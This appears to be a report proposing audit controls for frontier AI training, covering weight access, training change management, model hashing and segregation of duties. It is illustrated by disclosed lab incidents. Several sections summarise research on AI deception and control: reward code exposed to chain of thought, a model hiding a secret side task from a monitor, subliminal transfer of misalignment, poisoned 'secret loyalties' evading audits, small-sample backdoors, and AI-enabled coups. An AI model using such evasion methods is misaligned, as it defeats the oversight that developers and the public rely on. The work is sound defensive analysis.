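To support a statement like OpenAI's, a company would need a list of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at partners, and a list of every account the employee held or could have used. It would then check both lists against access logs that the employee could not edit, going back to when the employee joined, in this case July 2025. The logs would have to be complete, and someone would need to have tested beforehand that they record this kind of access.

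In the Cathedral case, the main question is whether any path led from the business systems to the weights. Network settings from the days of the intrusion would help answer it, as would records of any passwords or keys the agents could have seen in messages and documents. The IT systems are particularly important because IT staff often create accounts and reset passwords for everyone else. Outgoing traffic provides a separate check. If the environment that holds the weights sent out only 20 gigabytes in total during the intrusion, nobody sent a one-terabyte file from it.

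The public has seen the companies' conclusions but not these records, which is understandable because publishing the logs would help the next intruder. But an external auditor could examine them in private and report whether they support the statement. Anthropic could also disclose, at little risk, how long Cathedral was inside before the first alert. "Before they reported it" could mean an hour or several days, and the effectiveness of any limit on outgoing data depends on that interval.

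### The cost to safety researchers

These controls also slow down people with good reasons to use the weights. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and others retrain a model to see whether a dangerous ability is hidden in it. Many other safety tests only involve sending a model questions and reading its replies.

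Activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, take up a lot of space. If a model computes 10,000 numbers at each of 100 layers and stores each number in two bytes, every token (a word or part of a word) produces two megabytes. A thousand tokens, roughly a long page, produce two gigabytes, which take 27 minutes to send at 10 megabits a second. A million tokens take more than 18 days. Researchers therefore have to do this work inside the secure environment and take out only the results.

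That seems an acceptable tradeoff for a company's own staff, provided the environment has decent tools and enough chips. Slow approvals may be the bigger problem. If a safety team waits two days for each experiment while the team training the next model has standing access, the control makes the company less safe, and security logs won't show it. The company should measure how long each team waits for approval and, where the risk is low, let one approval cover a defined project for about a week.

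Outside researchers are worse off, because a company can always cite security as a reason to refuse them. Some refusals will be right, because each additional organization with a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. But an evaluator can work without a copy, either on the company's premises or by sending code for staff to run. A company that also rejects these options should have to explain why to its board.

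### The control written out

The control below is for the one-terabyte model and the limit of 10 megabits a second, and its numbers are illustrative. At that limit, 50 gigabytes take about 11 hours to leave. If security staff then need a full day to respond, about 16% of the file will have left by the time they stop the transfer. The 30-day total is meant to catch slower transfers. A breach of the rules counts as a failure even if nobody stole anything, for the same reason that a skipped bank comparison does.

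| | Access to the weights | Data leaving the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Nobody reads or copies the weights without a second person's approval, and programs do so only for registered jobs. | Security staff can stop any unapproved transfer before a full copy of the weights has left. |
| Who performs it | An approver who knows the project but does not work on it. The access system enforces the decision. | The network enforces the limit, and a security officer on duty investigates alerts. |
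| When | At every request. Access ends after eight hours, or after a week for an approved low-risk project. Security staff review all approvals monthly. | Continuously, including weekends. An alert follows 50 gigabytes in a day, or 200 in 30 days, to any unregistered destination. The officer responds within 24 hours. |
| What record remains | The requester, approver, reason, checkpoint, times and files read, in a log that neither person can edit. | Totals by destination, each alert and its outcome, and every exception with its owner and end date. |
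| What counts as failure | A read with no matching approval or registered job, a self-approved request, access after the end time, or a copy missing from the company's list. | A transfer above the limit without a signed exception, an alert left for more than 24 hours, or a gap in the records. |

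## Changes to data, training code and checkpoints: errors found in Anthropic's training runs

People authorized to work on a training run can change it by accident. Anthropic has disclosed several such accidents since May 2025, and they are some of the best public evidence of what change management over training would have to catch. None involved an intruder or a dishonest employee, but someone tampering deliberately could exploit the same gaps.

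### A dataset that never reached Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested early checkpoints saved partway through training. These checkpoints were far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. When testers told one to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. When a system prompt asked for help selling sham medical products, early checkpoints complied almost every time.

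While investigating, Anthropic found that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at the company, wrote on the day of release that a colleague had noticed the gap and mentioned it on Slack, and that the cause was at least partly a typo in a configuration file. The tests had shown that something was wrong, but finding the cause depended on somebody's memory. Neither account gives the duration of the mistake. Bowman recalls that the bad behavior persisted through "fairly substantial safety training", so the mistake probably lasted longer than a few hours.

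Anthropic restored the dataset, but it also had to change its fine-tuning in several other ways before the model improved. It doesn't think the omission was the sole cause. On the sham-products test, the final version returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

The problem also complicated an outside evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot that Anthropic never released, and advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic believes that excessive obedience to system prompts explains most, but not all, of what Apollo found. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model and relied on similar tests of its own.

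Anthropic has not published the typo, but some training programs skip any dataset they cannot find. A launch program should stop instead. It should also count the examples that a run reads from each dataset and compare the counts with the plan. If the run is using only 39 of 40 planned datasets, an engineer can then find out long before anyone tests the model.

The opposite error also occurred with Opus 4, which was trained on data that nobody meant to include. Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which a model played along with a fictional company, Jones Foods, that wanted it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. The transcripts got into the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fiction. Anthropic found the cause after an early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if Jones Foods were real.

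Anthropic added corrective training that largely removed the problem. It now marks such transcripts with canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let a filter find and exclude a document. But because the model had seen the material, Anthropic could no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment, and no retraining could fix this cheaply.

### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

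Recent models write out a chain of thought, or private reasoning, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This only works if training doesn't reward or penalize what the model writes in its reasoning. If the reward code penalizes a model for writing "I'll fake the result", the model may learn to fake the result without writing the sentence.

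In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

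Anthropic's account gives neither the date nor the method of the discovery. The error must have lasted for months, because it was already present in the training of Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for that model, dated February 10, stated that the company did not train models in ways that would directly reward reasoning for looking a particular way. The report's safety argument relied on this claim about the training code, which turned out to be wrong. Anthropic disclosed the error eight weeks after the report.

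Opus 4.6 had a smaller accident of the same type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the reward depended partly on private reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for long reports on topics related to misuse.

Anthropic does not know whether the larger error influenced the models' ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets, but thinks it plausibly could have. One result from Opus 4.6 is consistent with such an effect. In a test where the model had to complete a secret side task while a monitor watched, it mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. In February, Anthropic suggested two possible causes: training on reasoning text from earlier models, and the models sometimes doing their thinking in the visible answer. It did not mention the 8% error,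 which may have had nothing to do with the result, but researchers can overlook possible causes when the record of training is incomplete.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the larger error was easy to catch. It suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is about 1 in 4,000. But if the share is 0.01%, the chance of including even one is about 1%, and a reviewer would need roughly 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%.

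Redwood also proposes an automated test that alters only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes. A cruder test, which could run earlier, puts a random string into the reasoning of a dummy episode and searches for that string in everything the reward code receives. It needs to run only once for each type of task, so a rare task is as easy to check as a common one. It would miss a leak if another program summarized the reasoning first, so Redwood's test is worth running too.

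Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, and Redwood labels its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as speculation. Still, the check would be worthwhile unless the estimate is too low by a very large factor.

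Redwood mentions a third exposure, in Opus 4, which seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning away from the reward at all. Checking can't help with this kind of error until the company has written down a rule to check against.

### The same error at OpenAI

OpenAI found that some of its graders, models that read an episode and score it, could also see the reasoning of the model being trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI caught this by building a system to detect the fault and scanning its past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Accountants would call this system a detective control. It found the fault only after the affected models had been trained, but it can now check new training runs.

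OpenAI also found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that its measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behavior stayed fairly constant through the affected training. It repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern it would have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the tests to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, or about 15 in every million episodes overall, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning such wishes without changing either of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought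 this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

The lesson for controls is that finding out what an error did to a finished model is much harder than stopping the error. OpenAI had far more data than any auditor will get, and it could still only set a limit on how large the effect could have been.

### Change management for a training run

Software companies have managed code changes for decades, and much of their practice also applies to training runs. The main difference is that a fault in a training run's data or reward can leave every program running normally. For example, a team that changes the reward for programming tasks halfway through a run could introduce such a fault.

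The team starts with **versioned data and code**. Nobody can edit an existing version of a dataset or piece of reward code, so any change creates a new version and leaves the old one in place. The run's configuration specifies these exact versions rather than a folder such as "latest", whose contents may change.

A second engineer then **reviews the change before it is merged** into the code that everyone uses. For reward code, the reviewer should read several complete inputs to the grader as well as the altered lines, since the lines that leak the reasoning may be in a shared program that the change's author didn't edit. Redwood suspects that many groups at Anthropic built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. If so, competent reviews of each change could still have missed the fault.

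Anthropic examines its training tasks before use, looking for ways to earn reward by cheating and for instructions that conflict with the reward. It says that it found and fixed numerous problems this way, but that some faulty tasks got through and that it has not measured how well the process works. It could measure this by planting a few known faults among the tasks and counting how many the reviewers find.

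**Automatic checks** come next, when the team launches or restarts the run. The launch program compares the configuration with the approved one and stops the launch if a dataset is missing or a setting is out of range. It should also stop the launch if a check crashes. In another Anthropic exercise, Claude Opus 4.5 read the code for each training task in Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning and scored the risk that the task would encourage the model to seek power. Anthropic reported that no task scored above 18 out of 100, excluding a small minority on which the grader failed to run. The ungraded tasks may well have been harmless, but a reviewer should check them manually.

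Training teams also need an official way to make urgent repairs, or they will find ways around the controls. When a run fails at night, thousands of chips sit idle while someone looks for an approver. The company can approve a short list of repairs in advance, such as skipping one damaged batch of data, as long as the system records each use. Other emergency changes could go ahead with one engineer's approval if another engineer reviews them within a day.

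The change then goes into the **lineage record** of every checkpoint that follows it. Programs should write most of the record, because people forget things, especially during a repair.

| Entry | What it contains | What it helps someone find |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Its identity and the run that produced it | A fault that began in an earlier run |
| Data | The version of each dataset, with the number of examples planned and read | A dataset that the run skipped |
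| Source of generated data | The checkpoint that wrote the data, its instructions and any filters | Later models that trained on a faulty model's output |
| Code and settings | Versions of the training code, reward code and configuration, with the approvals | All checkpoints that a reward error affected |
| Interventions | Restarts, skipped batches and changed settings, with times and names | A repair that nobody reviewed |
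| Evaluations | The tests that staff ran on this exact checkpoint | A result that belongs to a different checkpoint |

If the new reward turns out to be faulty, the team needs a **tested rollback**, a way to return to the last good checkpoint and continue without the change. To resume training properly, it needs the weights, the run's position in the data, and the optimizer's state, which is a running record that the training code uses to size its adjustments. Because an untested backup may not work, the team should practice restoring a small run and confirm that the restored run behaves like the original.

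If a fault enters 30% of the way through a run and someone finds it at 90%, rolling back wastes 60% of the run's computing. Companies will often prefer to patch the model with corrective training, as Anthropic did after the Jones Foods accident. This is reasonable, but a patch can leave some of the fault's effects in place. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, nine months later, has a section on continued hallucinations about the same experiment. The lineage record should list the patch and the fault together so that later teams know to check for remaining effects.

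How often an auditor should check these controls depends on how often new models are released. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) put the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. At that rate, an annual audit could find an error only after three more models had inherited it. The automatic checks therefore have to run every time, and the auditor's job is mostly to confirm that they did.

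### What a hash proves

A lineage record can identify a file reliably by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's entire contents. File names are unreliable because two different files can have the same name. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whatever the file's size. Changing a single bit of a one-terabyte checkpoint gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

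To show that it released the model it evaluated, a company calculates the model file's hash twice. The evaluation system hashes the file it loads and records the result in the test report, and the release system hashes the file it is about to give customers. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. Both systems must hash the actual file, because copying the hash from a label would only show that the labels match. Large models occupy many files, so the company hashes each one and then hashes the list of hashes.

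A match is only useful if nobody has altered the report. The evaluation team can make alterations detectable by signing the report digitally with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has edited the recorded hash or the test result. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. A signature shows who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since, but not whether the tests were any good.

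The proof no longer applies once the company compresses the model. Suppose a weight of 0.7316 becomes 0.75 when the company stores it at lower precision. The file's bits change, so its hash changes too, and the new hash is no closer to the old one than an unrelated model's would be. Someone comparing the hashes therefore cannot tell whether the company did routine rounding or a month of secret retraining. Further fine-tuning also changes the hash.

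For compression, the problem is fairly easy to fix. The company records the input file, the program and settings used to convert it, and the output file. If the conversion always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can repeat it and compare hashes to confirm where the released file came from. The compressed model may still behave differently, so the company should also rerun at least the tests that came closest to the limit. Training runs rarely repeat exactly, so after further fine-tuning the company needs to evaluate the new model properly.

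A new system prompt, a weaker filter or a bug in the software that runs the model also changes what customers get without changing the hash of the weights. The signed list should therefore include the system prompt, the filters and the version of that software.

Developers often have decent reasons to test an earlier checkpoint. For dangerous abilities, Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot of Opus 4.6 achieved, a cautious choice. But it also ran a test for hidden codes in the model's reasoning on a snapshot from before the end of training, because the test was expensive. It expected such codes to develop gradually, and most of the reinforcement learning was already complete. This is plausible, but the smaller exposure error was concentrated late in training, the part this snapshot would have covered least. Developers need to argue that a pass on an earlier checkpoint still holds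 for the final one, and they should record which tests depend on such an argument.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it published a leaderboard score for a different model from the one developers could download. Meta announced that a version of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 and placed second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta described this version as an experimental chat model and said in smaller print that it had optimized the model for conversation.

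Users noticed that the ranked model and the downloadable version wrote very differently. In response, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customized. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta knew it had two versions, so this was not an accident like the missing dataset. But if every leaderboard entry had included a hash of the model tested, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have compared hashes and found within minutes that the two models were different. The public cannot calculate the hash of a model that stays on a company's servers, so an auditor would have to do it inside the company.

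### Why the record must name the model that wrote the data

Developers increasingly train models on text from other models. Opus 4.6 learned some of its early behavior from reasoning transcripts by earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Those models had also learned from their predecessors, and Anthropic notes that the chain goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A filter can catch visibly bad data, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a trait may pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

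Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment they told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data did not contain the word "owl".

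The researchers repeated the experiment with a more worrying teacher, which had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers, such as recommending violence, to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time. The original model gave none in the same test, and students of normal teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

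The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message that any reader could decode. To see why a shared origin matters, suppose the teacher is the original model with a small change Δ in its weights, and let J describe how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the same original and takes one small step toward those outputs, its weights move in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of JᵀJΔ and Δ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, the squared length of JΔ, which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument fails.

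Researchers disagree about how much this matters for frontier training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect has appeared in several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check what role LoRA played in the GPT-4.1 result. The calculation above doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only one small step and can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a full run.

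If the LoRA explanation is right, companies that train all the weights face less risk. They should still record the source of their data, because doing so takes very little effort and models also inherit traits from training data in ordinary ways. Redwood raises the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones. If a company discovers a fault in one model, it needs to list every dataset that model generated and every later model trained on any of them. A label such as "Synthetic math problems, filtered" is too vague for this. The record has to identify the exact checkpoint that generated the data, since two snapshots of one model can differ as much as the early and final versions of Opus 4 did.

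### The control written out

The control below covers changes made during a run and the identity of the resulting model. The numbers are illustrative. The weekly sample of 100 is large enough to catch an error like the one that affected 8% of episodes, and the marker test at launch is meant to catch rarer ones. Passing this control does not show whether the model is fit for release, which is decided at the release gate.

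| | Changes to a training run | Identity of the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A run uses all the data, code and settings that the company approved for it, and no others. | Customers receive the checkpoint that evaluators tested, or a recorded conversion of it that passed a second test. |
| Who performs it | An engineer who did not write the change reviews it. The launch program enforces the approved configuration. | The release program compares hashes. An evaluator outside the training team signs the test results. |
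| When | Before every merge, launch and restart. A reviewer reads 100 random reward inputs each week, and the team practices a rollback every three months. | At evaluation, after every conversion or further fine-tuning, at release, and daily on the computers that serve customers. |
| What record remains | The lineage record of each checkpoint, the output of every automatic check, and the reviewer's notes on the weekly sample. | Signed hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software, with the test results and conversion records. |
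| What counts as failure | A missing or unapproved dataset, reward code that receives private reasoning, a crashed check that did not stop the launch, or an emergency change without a review within 24 hours. | A hash that does not match and has no conversion record, a test result from another checkpoint without a written justification, or a converted model in use without a second test. |

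## Dividing duties over a training run: insider changes at ByteDance and xAI

The faults in Anthropic's training runs were accidents, but people with legitimate access can also change a system on purpose. The usual safeguard is segregation of duties, and two companies have publicly described what happens without it. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. In 2025, xAI twice had to explain unapproved edits to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok.

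### The ByteDance intern

The intern was a doctoral student on ByteDance's advertising technology team. ByteDance fired the intern in August 2024 but said nothing publicly until October, after rumors had spread on Chinese social media. It then confirmed that the intern had been "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The project belonged to a different team in the same department, according to heise online's *Rumors "greatly exaggerated"*.

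The scale of the damage is disputed. The rumors were that the interference involved more than 8,000 graphics cards and caused losses of millions of dollars. ByteDance called a figure of tens of millions "seriously exaggerated", as translated in Fox Business's *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*, and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or main AI models. Futurism found commenters under ByteDance's post who didn't believe this. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but ByteDance had an interest in playing the damage down, and no outsider has published an estimate.

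In November 2024 ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The company alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of anger over how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual to sue an intern for so much. The sum is only ByteDance's claim, so it doesn't settle the dispute over losses. No judgment appears to be public.

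ByteDance has not explained how an intern on the advertising team could alter another team's training. If its account is right, the most useful control would have been a routine rule that only members of a project can change its code and that another member must approve each change. The intern would then have needed an accomplice or a stolen account.

Sabotage of this kind can last for weeks because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. A team that suspects tampering can rerun the failed stretch from its last good checkpoint, using approved code on separate machines. If the problem disappears, something in the original environment caused it, though that could still be a faulty chip rather than tampering.

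### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

The xAI cases involved edits to Grok's production system prompt rather than to a training run, and the edits took effect immediately. A company can reverse such an edit in minutes, whereas a change to a training run alters the weights and may go unnoticed until much later. The cases are relevant here because of how the edits got past review.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as quoted by Latin Times. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change once users reported it, according to The Decoder (2025).

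eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change. This matters because it suggests a different failure. If an employee could publish a new prompt without anyone's approval, the control was badly designed. If reviewers had the change in front of them and let it through, the design may have been fine and its operation was deficient. Hiring people who fit the culture better fixes neither.

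On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone at xAI changed the prompt that Grok used for replies on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, as Engadget described in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident".

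xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. The added checks are the more important remedy, since they prevent a bad edit. Publishing the prompts is a detective control that relies on outsiders, and it works only if the published prompt is the one in use. It may still work fairly well, because users caught the February change by reading the prompt. Nobody outside a company can read its reward code, so a training run needs someone inside to do the same job.

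Engadget notes that xAI did not say what happened to the people involved in May. In February, Babuschkin had said that Musk was not involved "at any point". An outsider cannot check such a statement, but an auditor could if the company recorded who requested, wrote and approved each change. The record would also protect an employee blamed for a change that a manager had ordered.

### Which duties one person may combine

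The table divides a training run into six duties. "No" marks a pair that one person must not hold on the same run.

| | Choose data | Write reward code | Launch the run | Approve changes | Run evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Write reward code** | Yes | | | | |
| **Launch the run** | Yes | Yes | | | |
| **Approve changes** | No* | No* | No* | | |
| **Run evaluations** | No | No | No | No | |
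| **Decide on release** | No | No | No | No | No |

*These apply to each change separately, so two engineers may approve each other's work but never their own.

One researcher can choose data, write reward code and launch the run, because these tasks are hard to separate and somebody else approves each change. Someone else should write and run the evaluation. Otherwise, the researcher could put the test questions into the training data. They might also make the same mistake in the reward code and the evaluation, and the model would then score well on the behavior that the mistake had taught it.

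Evaluators should not decide on release, because whoever decides will be under pressure to meet a date, and the easiest way to meet it is to drop a test. If the duties are split, the evaluator records a bad result and someone else has to sign to override it. Even a small run therefore needs two engineers who review each other, an evaluator, and someone who decides on release. Four people is not many for a run that costs millions of dollars.

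Two engineers who always review each other's changes may start approving them without reading them. The company can check its records for signs of this, such as one engineer approving a colleague's 400-line changes in under a minute.

The table also leaves out the person who administers the permissions. An administrator who can assign any duty to any account could take on all six. The administrator should hold none of them on any run, and a second person should receive a notice whenever a permission changes. An auditor should probably start with this account, since a flaw here means the divisions in the rest of the table can't be relied on.

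### Emergency access

When an urgent repair is needed and no approver is available, emergency access lets one engineer act without a second approval for a short time. IT staff often call it "break-glass" access, after the glass on fire alarms.

The engineer on duty states a reason and receives extra permissions that expire after, say, four hours. The system immediately alerts a second person, saves a checkpoint, and records every command in a log the engineer can't edit. The engineer may return the run to a state that someone has already approved, for instance by restoring a checkpoint, and may make small repairs to keep it going, but should not be able to add new reward code or new data. If the reward is wrong, the engineer can pause the run until morning, even if that leaves some chips idle.

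Within 24 hours, a reviewer who was not on duty compares the log with the stated reason to check whether the engineer did only what the emergency required. Until the reviewer signs, the system marks every later checkpoint as provisional, and nobody can send it for release. This gives the training team a reason to get the review done. If the reviewer rejects the change, the team goes back to the checkpoint saved before the change.

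The company should also count how often staff use emergency access. Forty uses in a month would mean either that the run is very unstable or that staff are using emergency access to skip review.

### Hidden loyalties and concentrated power

An angry intern can waste a company's money, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much worse possibility, in which a small group uses its control over AI to seize power. In the past, anyone who tried this needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems did that work, fewer people would be able to refuse, and much would depend on whom the systems obeyed. A few people who controlled training could give a model a hidden loyalty, meaning a disposition to advance their interests without telling its users. Every copy of the model would have this loyalty, and a model that helped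 to train its successor might pass it on.

The argument depends on whether anyone can build such a loyalty and keep it hidden. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes simple backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off bad behavior, from sophisticated loyalties, which a model pursues on its own in many situations. It treats simple backdoors as already feasible. In June 2026 it judged that models still lacked the awareness and agency for sophisticated loyalties but might acquire them soon.

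Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already showed certain extreme views. In new test conversations, they did so about 70% of the time when the user showed those views, and at most once in 40 conversations when the user did not.

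Auditors who could only exchange text with the models mostly failed to detect the behavior. They found nothing with five standard techniques, even when they knew the condition that triggered it. When they instead knew the politician's name, they detected it in at most 17% of attempts. Real auditors would rarely know the condition or the name.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they looked. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating did, which is still enough to start an investigation.

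These were fairly small models, and the loyalty showed up less reliably when an automated auditor led the conversation. Lamerton and Roger did not try examining the models' internals, which may work better. But they warn that an attacker could write poisoned data that looks harmless, like the lists of numbers in the experiments on subliminal learning. For now, the result is a good reason not to rely on testing the finished model. A company has a better chance of stopping a hidden loyalty while it can still see who is adding what to the training data.

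The people best placed to do this may be senior. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries, and an executive may be able to give orders to all four people in the table. The rule therefore has to bind executives too, and reports of any exception should go directly to the board committee. A group that includes the approver and the evaluator could still collude, but dividing duties means more people have to take part, and each of them might refuse or tell someone.

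### How few documents it takes

A small amount of bad data can affect a model even when it is mixed with far more clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes from scratch, including some documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough for every model, from 600 million parameters to 13 billion, but 100 were not. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

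The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. This time the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a very simple behavior, and a hidden loyalty probably takes more data to install. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to install a fixed trigger and phrase, but they needed their full training set to install the loyalty. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in one of their experiments further training on clean data weakened a backdoor. Their 250-document finding undermines the idea that larger datasets are automatically safer, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can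 corrupt a finished frontier model.

Suppose a company requires a second approval only for sources that make up more than 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 260 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly 1/600 of the threshold, so one employee could have added them without a second approval. The company should require a second approval for every source, whatever its size.

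Random checks don't fill this gap. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing any of the 250. The company needs to know who added each source and who approved it, and to run automatic checks over the entire collection. A model can probably read all of the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller.

Dividing duties does little to protect against malicious text from the public web, which strangers can write. The company depends on filters for that text, and the person who maintains a filter should need approval to loosen it. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples fall somewhere between employees and strangers. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker might infiltrate these contractors, so their work should be treated as coming from outside the company even if it arrives through an employee's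 account.

### The cost to research

An obvious objection to dividing duties is that it slows research down. Researchers try many ideas that don't work, and they would find it frustrating to get approval for each one. If a company runs 1,000 experiments a week and each review takes half an hour, it needs 500 hours of reviewing a week, which is full-time work for more than 12 people. Those reviewers would soon get tired and approve everything.

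Most experiments don't need the full division of duties, which can be limited to runs that produce a model for release or for wide use inside the company. If 20 changes a week affect such runs, reviewing them takes ten hours. Researchers can do as they like elsewhere, but any data, code or checkpoint they move from an experiment into a controlled run needs the same approval as any other change. Checkpoints are the hardest to approve, because the reviewer has to rely on the checkpoint's lineage record. If there is no record, the team should repeat the work in a controlled run.

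This seems like a good compromise, but it would have exempted the ByteDance project, which the company described as research that did not affect its products. Exempt runs still need the basic rule that people outside a project can't change its code. That rule would disrupt very little work, since researchers rarely have a good reason to edit another project's code.

### When AI agents write and review the code

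Reviewing would be much cheaper if AI agents did it. Suppose one agent writes a change to the training code and two others review it, and each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same faults. For two reviewers who each miss a share *p*, and whose misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is:

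*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, 64 get through, compared with 10 if the reviewers' errors were independent. A single reviewer would let through 100, so adding the second stops 36 more, far fewer than the 90 the company might expect.

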